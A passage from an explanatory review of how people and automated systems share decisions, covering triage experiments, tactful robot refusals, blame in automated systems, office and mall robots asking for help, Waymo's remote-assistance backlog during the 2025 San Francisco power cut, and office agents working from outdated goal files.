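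The other two measures were less informative. Felt control did not differ significantly between the designs, although people reported less moral strain when the machine decided everything. A hospital that relied on questionnaires about control would therefore have missed that the designs performed quite differently. The match with personal values was close to zero in every condition, even when a machine programmed with those values made all the decisions. Either the values rarely affected who got a bed, or the measure failed to detect their effect.

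### Invented patients and real stakes

The professionals rated the realism of the triage task at about 76 out of 100. The laypeople took part in February 2021, when Dutch newspapers were discussing what would happen if hospitals ran out of beds, and some participants told the experimenter that their decisions weighed on them. But no one could die as a result of those decisions, and participants didn't have to face a patient's family or a disciplinary board.

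It is hard to predict how real stakes would change people's behaviour. A doctor who fears an inquiry might follow the program's advice more closely so that she can cite it afterwards, or she might ignore it because she would have to defend the decision as her own. The experiments also lasted about two hours, so they cannot show whether people check a machine less carefully after it has been right for six months.

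People's stated values may also change. Participants answered general questions, such as whether age should matter when beds are scarce, and Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that such questions leave out the emotions of an actual choice. Someone who agrees that younger patients should come first may find it impossible to act on that when the older patient is in front of her.

Invented scenarios often limit the choices too. *Robots in the moral loop* criticises earlier research for relying on dilemmas in which the only choice is whether to sacrifice someone. On a real ward, the physician might borrow a monitor from another department, transfer a patient, or ask whether one of the patients wants intensive care. The triage task offered a ward bed as a middle course, but none of these other options.

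### Recognising a sensitive case

A machine that allocates cases by sensitivity has to recognise the sensitive ones. Researchers can write moral rules for it or let it learn from people's judgements. Written rules may be too abstract to apply or too rigid for new conditions, and a machine that learns from past decisions may also learn to overlook what people overlooked.

The machine in the 2021 experiment passed a decision to the physician only when two patients had the same score and only one bed was available. If the physician gave priority to people under 60 and set no other priorities, the nurse would score 3.25 and the teacher 2.75. Because the scores differ, the machine would choose between two severely ill people by age without asking the physician, based on her answer to a general question about age earlier in the day.

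The heart-monitor example suggests a better test, in which the program would work out who gets the bed under several principles that people take seriously, and hand the case over if the answers differ. It would still need other triggers, such as a recorded refusal of treatment or a request for private information, which a score based on symptoms and social group does not include.

Any such test will miss some sensitive decisions and flag some routine ones. In a hypothetical week of 200 decisions, 10 are sensitive. If the program catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the other 190, it misses one and sends the physician 47 cases (9 sensitive and 38 routine). At four minutes each, these take her about three hours. A more cautious setting might catch all 10 but wrongly flag half of the others, giving her 105 cases and seven hours of work. With about nine in ten of those cases being routine,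 she would probably start approving them without much thought.

False alarms are visible, but when the program misses a sensitive case, it makes the moral decision itself and nobody may realise there was one to make. A hospital could estimate how often this happens by having a physician review a random sample of the cases the program handled itself.

A case can also become sensitive because of earlier routine ones. Suppose the program gives the second-to-last intensive-care bed to someone who might have managed on the ward. The decision looks simple because no one else needs the bed yet. When the teacher and the nurse arrive an hour later, the physician has one bed instead of two. A program that checks each patient separately will not detect this problem, so it should hand decisions over to the physician while there are still a few beds left.

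The machines in both triage experiments followed fixed rules, so the results don't show how well a language model would recognise sensitive cases. A language model could use a doctor's written notes, which might mention that a patient has refused a ventilator. A hospital would still have to test the model on cases that people had judged independently, since it can give a convincing reason for a poor decision.

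### Refusals and questions that seem to condone

When a person asks for something wrong, a robot can refuse under the conditions described earlier, but refusing on moral grounds implies criticism of the person. Linguists call this a face threat, a remark that damages the listener's standing or limits their freedom. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, argue that the face threat should be proportional to the seriousness of the wrong. If a nurse tells the robot to skip a hand-cleaning station, it might suggest stopping there first. If a visitor tells it to hand over another patient's morphine, it should say plainly that this would be wrong.

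In one study, people watched videos of a robot refusing unethical commands. When the wording didn't suit the offence, they found the robot too polite, too direct or too harsh, and liked it less. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, also hold that people expect a robot's response to be proportionate, and compare several politeness strategies for achieving this. A robot should probably also allow for its own mistakes. For example, a nurse may have cleaned her hands without the robot noticing, and a harsh refusal would then wrongly accuse her of not cleaning them.

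A robot can also do harm by asking a question. Many robots that use language ask for clarification as soon as they detect that an instruction could refer to more than one thing. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain that asking this early can bypass the robot's moral reasoning. Suppose a visitor says "Read me her notes" in a room with two female patients. If the robot asks "The patient by the window or the one by the door?", it implies that it would read the visitor either woman's private notes, even if its rules would have stopped it once the visitor answered.

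Their earlier experiments found that such questions can mislead people about what the robot would do and can weaken their sense that the action is wrong. In the first experiments, participants read descriptions of these exchanges. The effect appeared again when participants in a later experiment watched a robot talk to another person. Jackson and Williams (2019) argue in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* that robots are especially likely to have this influence because people naturally perceive them as moral agents. The experiments measured people's judgements shortly after the exchange, so they are weak evidence that a nurse would become careless about privacy after months with such a robot.

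Calibrated help requests carry the same risk, so a robot should check whether each option is permissible before it asks. If neither is permissible, it should refuse. If only one is, it can offer that one and explain why it left out the other. It should give its moral reason even when it also has a practical one, because a robot that tells the visitor "I can't open that file" suggests that it would read out the notes if it could.

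### Blame without control

The main objection to leaving sensitive decisions to people is that they may get the blame without having had any real control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, for example, the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges.

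Elish's most detailed example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. Two days earlier, workers had mistakenly left the valves on a backup supply closed, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators could not directly read the cooling water level and relied on the level in a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

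Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had run the plant for weeks despite a pipe that kept clogging. News reports mostly blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

A physician can end up in the same position. If a program assigns beds all night and wakes her when one is left, she has a few minutes to choose between two patients, and the decision will be recorded as hers even though she did not create the shortage. Van der Waa and colleagues (2020) warn that a badly applied division of work can turn the person into an "ethical scapegoat".

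One reply, from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, is to trace responsibility back to whoever could have prevented the problem. They discuss pilots who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system. A pilot should check beforehand that the system will let him do what he should, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If the engineers and inspectors failed him, they are responsible. This is a fair way to assign blame, but Three Mile Island shows that the public may not follow it, even when investigators have found the wider causes.

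Designers can also give the person control earlier, by letting her decide at the start of a shift which patients the program may handle and how many beds it must keep free. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest changing the surroundings so that hard choices come up less often, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. But early control has to feel real to the person who has it. The seven professionals had set the machine's values themselves and still felt no responsibility for what it did, and people who don't feel responsible are unlikely to supervise closely.

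Removing the person would leave patients with nobody to appeal to. A hospital can instead treat a handover as valid only if the person had the information, the time and at least two workable options. If the program recorded all three whenever it handed over a case, an inquiry could determine whether a physician had a choice before judging the decision.

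## Observations of robots and AI agents at work

People in a laboratory study have agreed to work with the robot and have little else to do. In a mall, in an office or on a street, people can ignore the robot, and it may need help when nobody is free. Researchers in these settings can rarely control the other conditions that affect their results, and when a company runs the robots, it decides which figures to publish.

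### A guide robot in a shopping mall

Skantze and Irfan tested predictive turn-taking in a laboratory with headset microphones, so their test did not show whether the method would work in a noisy place. In *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) tried it in an Osaka shopping mall on Sota, a 30-centimetre humanoid robot that gives directions. They trained voice activity projection, the model that forecasts who will be talking over the next two seconds, on Japanese conversations with added background noise.

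In one version of the system, this model ran on a local computer and decided when a visitor had finished speaking. If it missed the end of a turn, the robot used Google's online speech recognition instead. The other version used only Google's service, so every decision had to wait for the network. Each version ran for one day in February 2025, and 71 people talked to each.

| Average | Online recognition only | With the turn-taking model |
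|---|---|---|
| Robot's response time | 2.14 s | 1.15 s |
| Visitors' response time | 2.61 s | 2.35 s |
| Length of interaction | 54 s | 56 s |
| Times both spoke at once | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Times a visitor rephrased something | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Only the differences in response time were statistically significant. The robot replied faster without talking over people more often, which is encouraging because a shorter silence threshold would normally cause more interruptions.

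Each version ran for only one day, so differences between the days could explain part of the result. The published averages suggest that Google's responses were faster on the second version's day. The turn-taking model made 51% of the decisions that day, with an average response time of 0.71 seconds. For the overall average to be 1.15 seconds, the responses that relied on Google must have taken about 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds on the other day. The network may have been faster, the mall may have been quieter, or the turn-taking model may have taken over the cases in which Google was slowest. If Google's responses had still taken 2.14 seconds, the overall average would have fallen to about 1.4 seconds, so the model probably accounts for most of the improvement. Switching between the two versions every hour would have given a fairer comparison.

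Fifteen visitors for each version also rated the robot on 15 items. Three ratings improved significantly: how smooth the conversation was (from 4.67 to 6.13 out of 7), how easy the robot was to use, and how well it met expectations. With 15 tests at the usual 5% level, chance would produce at least one false positive about half the time if the tests were independent, and none of the three results would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Ratings didn't change significantly on the two items most directly about speed, which were the pace of the conversation and frustration with slow responses. The ratings are therefore much weaker evidence than the response times.

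### Office robots that ask for help with the lift

The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University are wheeled robots that carry messages and objects around an office building. They have no arms, so they cannot press a lift button. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) describes how a CoBot asks a person to press the button and hold the doors, drives in, and then asks for the floor it needs.

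A CoBot that needs help with the lift could wait there until someone comes, which hardly bothers anyone but may take a long time. It could also fetch somebody from an office, which is quicker but interrupts their work. When Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people, most thought the robot should wait at the lift first, and 80% said they would be more willing to leave their office if it had already tried that.

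The robot therefore waits at the lift first, for as long as it would take to fetch somebody. If fetching somebody takes about three minutes, the robot spends about six minutes in the worst case, twice what it would have spent by going to an office at once. The time limit comes from a standard puzzle about whether to rent or buy skis when you don't know how often you will ski.

It then chooses the office with the lowest expected cost. Leaving out some of the terms, and assuming that sensors show the person is in, the cost is

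trip to the office + burden of asking + P(agrees) × walk back to the lift + P(refuses) × penalty for failing.

Suppose the penalty is 10. One office is a minute away, but its occupant is busy and has already helped this morning. The burden of asking her is 3, and she will agree with probability 0.4, so the expected total is 1 + 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 10.4. Another office is two minutes away, and its occupant is free and hasn't helped for a week. The burden of asking him is 1, and he will agree with probability 0.9, so the expected total is 2 + 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.8. The robot should go to the more distant office. The full calculation also accounts for whether the person knows how to help and whether somebody else may have reached the lift by the time they get there.

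That last possibility matters because people dislike making an unnecessary trip. In the survey, 69% said they would help again within eight hours if nobody else had been at the lift, compared with 47% if someone had. People also said they would be less willing if the robot had asked them recently or often. These answers are the main evidence on how repeated requests affect willingness to help, but respondents were only imagining a robot at their door. Rosenthal and Veloso did not follow office workers for months to see when they stopped answering.

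In the first phase of the real deployment, the robot only waited at the lift. It completed 66 tasks between floors, and help arrived after one minute on average. That was surprisingly quick, given that people used the lifts only once every five to ten minutes, depending on the floor. Rosenthal and Veloso found that people were following the robot around out of curiosity. A hospital that tried out a robot for two weeks could easily mistake this curiosity for lasting willingness to help.

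By the second phase, the novelty had worn off. The robot now used the new method and waited 190 seconds on average before it went looking for someone. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one-minute figure because it leaves out the trip to an office. It may also reflect the robot's waiting limit as much as people's behaviour. In simulation, a robot that went straight to an office nearly always found a helper in under three minutes, so a limit based on that time would send the robot away after about three minutes whenever nobody came.

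The 66 completed tasks show that people helped often enough for the robot to do its job, but not what share of requests they accepted. A later study, *I Can't Help Myself!* (Liang, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), also lacks this figure, for a different reason. The researchers drove a remotely operated robot around two university buildings and had it ask strangers for directions. In about five hours, 111 people gave directions and agreed to let the researchers use the recordings. The researchers did not count people who ignored the robot or said no, because those people had not consented to take part. The study can show how people give directions to a robot, but it leaves out those who ignore or refuse it, whom a hospital would most need to know about.

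Any rate of helping would also depend on the workplace. In the hospital study by Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), a delivery robot was much less welcome on an acute medical ward than on an obstetrics unit. A hospital that had tried it only in obstetrics might have bought one for every ward. A hospital could test whether interruptions caused the difference by moving the robot's deliveries on the medical ward to less busy hours. If staff still hardly tolerated it, something else, such as crowded corridors, would be the more likely cause.

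### Remote help for driverless cars

A CoBot asks whoever is nearby for help, but a driverless car usually has nobody on board who can help, so it sends its question to a remote operator. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, calls this remote assistance. Its operators answer questions and give advice, while the car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, who wants federal oversight, covers seven companies that develop or run self-driving vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can work out how many operators a fleet needs.

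Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote operators were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. This ratio can work only if few cars need help at the same time. About half of Waymo's operators are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Suppose 20 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a question from a car. Together they can handle 40 questions a minute, so if 36 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If the rate rises by a quarter to 45, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait nearly four minutes. Even if the rate then falls back to 36, the queue will take more than half an hour to clear.

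A company whose robots rarely ask for help on average can still receive more requests at once than its staff can answer. KnowNo and similar methods calibrate one robot's decisions and assume that a person is always available to answer. But a power cut can make hundreds of self-driving cars request help with the same kind of junction in the same hour.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledged that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that slow answers added to the congestion.

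According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals failed as early as noon but caused its cars little trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose well above the normal number and answers began to take longer. Some cars stayed at junctions while they waited. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The company and the city described the effects differently. The city's figures come from an account of a March 2026 hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

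| Question | Waymo's filing | City's account |
|---|---|---|
| How many cars stalled? | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, in an area where 829 of its cars operated | Over 1,500 cars |
| How many did people have to retrieve? | Just under 4% of the stops | At least 63 |
| What happened to emergency crews? | They had to move two cars | At least three cars got in their way, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes |

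The city almost certainly mistook stops for cars in its first figure of 1,500, because only 829 cars operated in the area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. The retrieval figures are consistent, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

The accounts of how stalled cars affected emergency crews are also consistent, but Waymo's leaves out most of the harm. Its filing counts only cars that crews moved by hand, but a car can block an ambulance without being moved. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative had said at a conference three weeks after the power cut that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". That may be accurate, but one of the blocked crews was on its way to the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

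Waymo's own description of a backlog means that, for a time, requests arrived faster than the available staff could handle them. News reports mostly repeated this description, so they don't confirm it independently. Nobody outside the company can tell how large the shortage was, because the filing omits the number of requests and the number of operators working, and at the March hearing the company's representatives declined to give the ratio of operators to cars. The figure of 70 operators dates from two months after the power cut.

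It is also unclear how many of the questions were necessary. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new and small. In the filing, it also says that nobody can be certain a car needed the operator's help unless an expert reviews each stop. The cars may have asked more often than they needed to, like the robots in *Introspective Planning* that asked about clear instructions. That would have been a minor nuisance with a few dozen cars, but it became a traffic problem with hundreds.

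Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports his view, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend the service. But the software also contributed, because it made the cars wait for answers at junctions, where a stopped car does harm. A robot in Fong's earlier system would have stopped waiting after a time and decided for itself, but that might be just as dangerous at a dark junction. A better fallback would be to pull over before the junction whenever answers are slow.

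Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also now mark an area as having a power cut, which makes the cars there ask less often. This should shorten the queue, but the cars will also cross more dark junctions without asking an operator. To judge whether this is safe, regulators would need to know how often operators had answered "no".

At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge also slowed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach the company. City officials said one response took almost an hour. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. Answering questions in the order they arrive doesn't ensure that. Two delivery robots facing each other in a hospital corridor could cause the same problem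 on a small scale.

Operators can also give wrong answers, and the software doesn't always catch them. All seven companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his report says the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an operator gave it incorrect information. This one incident doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

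The report also criticises the delay in sending signals to operators abroad, which Waymo puts at 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. Such delays could matter if an operator were steering, but they are tiny compared with the minutes that cars spent waiting during the power cut. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the event showed a need to regulate remote operation. A useful rule would limit how long a car may wait for an answer in traffic, and require companies to show that they can meet that limit when many cars request help at once.

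### Written goals that go out of date

Software agents in an office can read the team's goals from shared files instead of asking a person each time. This interrupts people less, but the files may no longer match what the team wants. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups that worked with such agents. The third was the researchers' own group at Microsoft.

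The first was a small scientific team that analysed biological data. It kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a store called Common Context, which both people and agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team questions one at a time. Three people gave three different answers to one of these questions, so the exercise uncovered disagreements that nobody had noticed. But the team settled such disagreements by talking around the screen, and much of that reasoning was never recorded in the files. When one member handed work to another, the recipient could see from the code what the agent had done, but often not why.

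The second was a machine-learning research team that planned its work in quarterly and two-week cycles. Its members wrote down shared objectives but came to interpret them slightly differently between meetings. Everyone believed they were working towards the same thing, so nobody saw a reason to check. Members reported that agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could keep up with.

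The third case is the clearest example of a plan staying in place after the thinking behind it had changed. The researchers kept their goals and specifications in a shared store, the Assembly, and their agents consulted these files first. The researchers developed their ideas in meetings and while working on drafts, but often left the goal files unchanged. Some of the newer thinking was in the transcripts of 186 meetings, where an agent was much less likely to find it. The shared store held no records of people's conversations with agents.

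The logical framework for robots relies on contradictions between entries, so it would not easily detect this kind of error. Suppose a ward's goal file instructs the scheduling program to keep two beds free for patients from another hospital, whose ward is closed for repairs. The repairs finish and everybody on the ward knows it, but nobody edits the file. No entry contradicts the instruction, so the program keeps holding two beds empty. If the file had also included the reason for the instruction, the program could have asked whether the repairs were still going on.

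Lindley and colleagues propose that teams keep track of the status of each goal or plan as well as its content. A goal may be current or historical, and some members may accept it while others oppose it. Constant checking would waste time, so they suggest checking the status at "consequential moments", when an agent is about to act on something that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. These would include giving away the last free bed but not drafting tomorrow's staff list.

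Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that the three cases can't test their framework, because they used the cases to develop and illustrate it. The first study had four participants and the second had seven, and the researchers used AI tools to help analyse the interviews. In the third, the researchers studied their own use of software they had built. They didn't measure how often an agent acted on an outdated goal or what the consequences were. To test the framework, researchers could have some teams confirm their goals before each consequential action, leave others to work as usual, and compare how much work each group had to redo.
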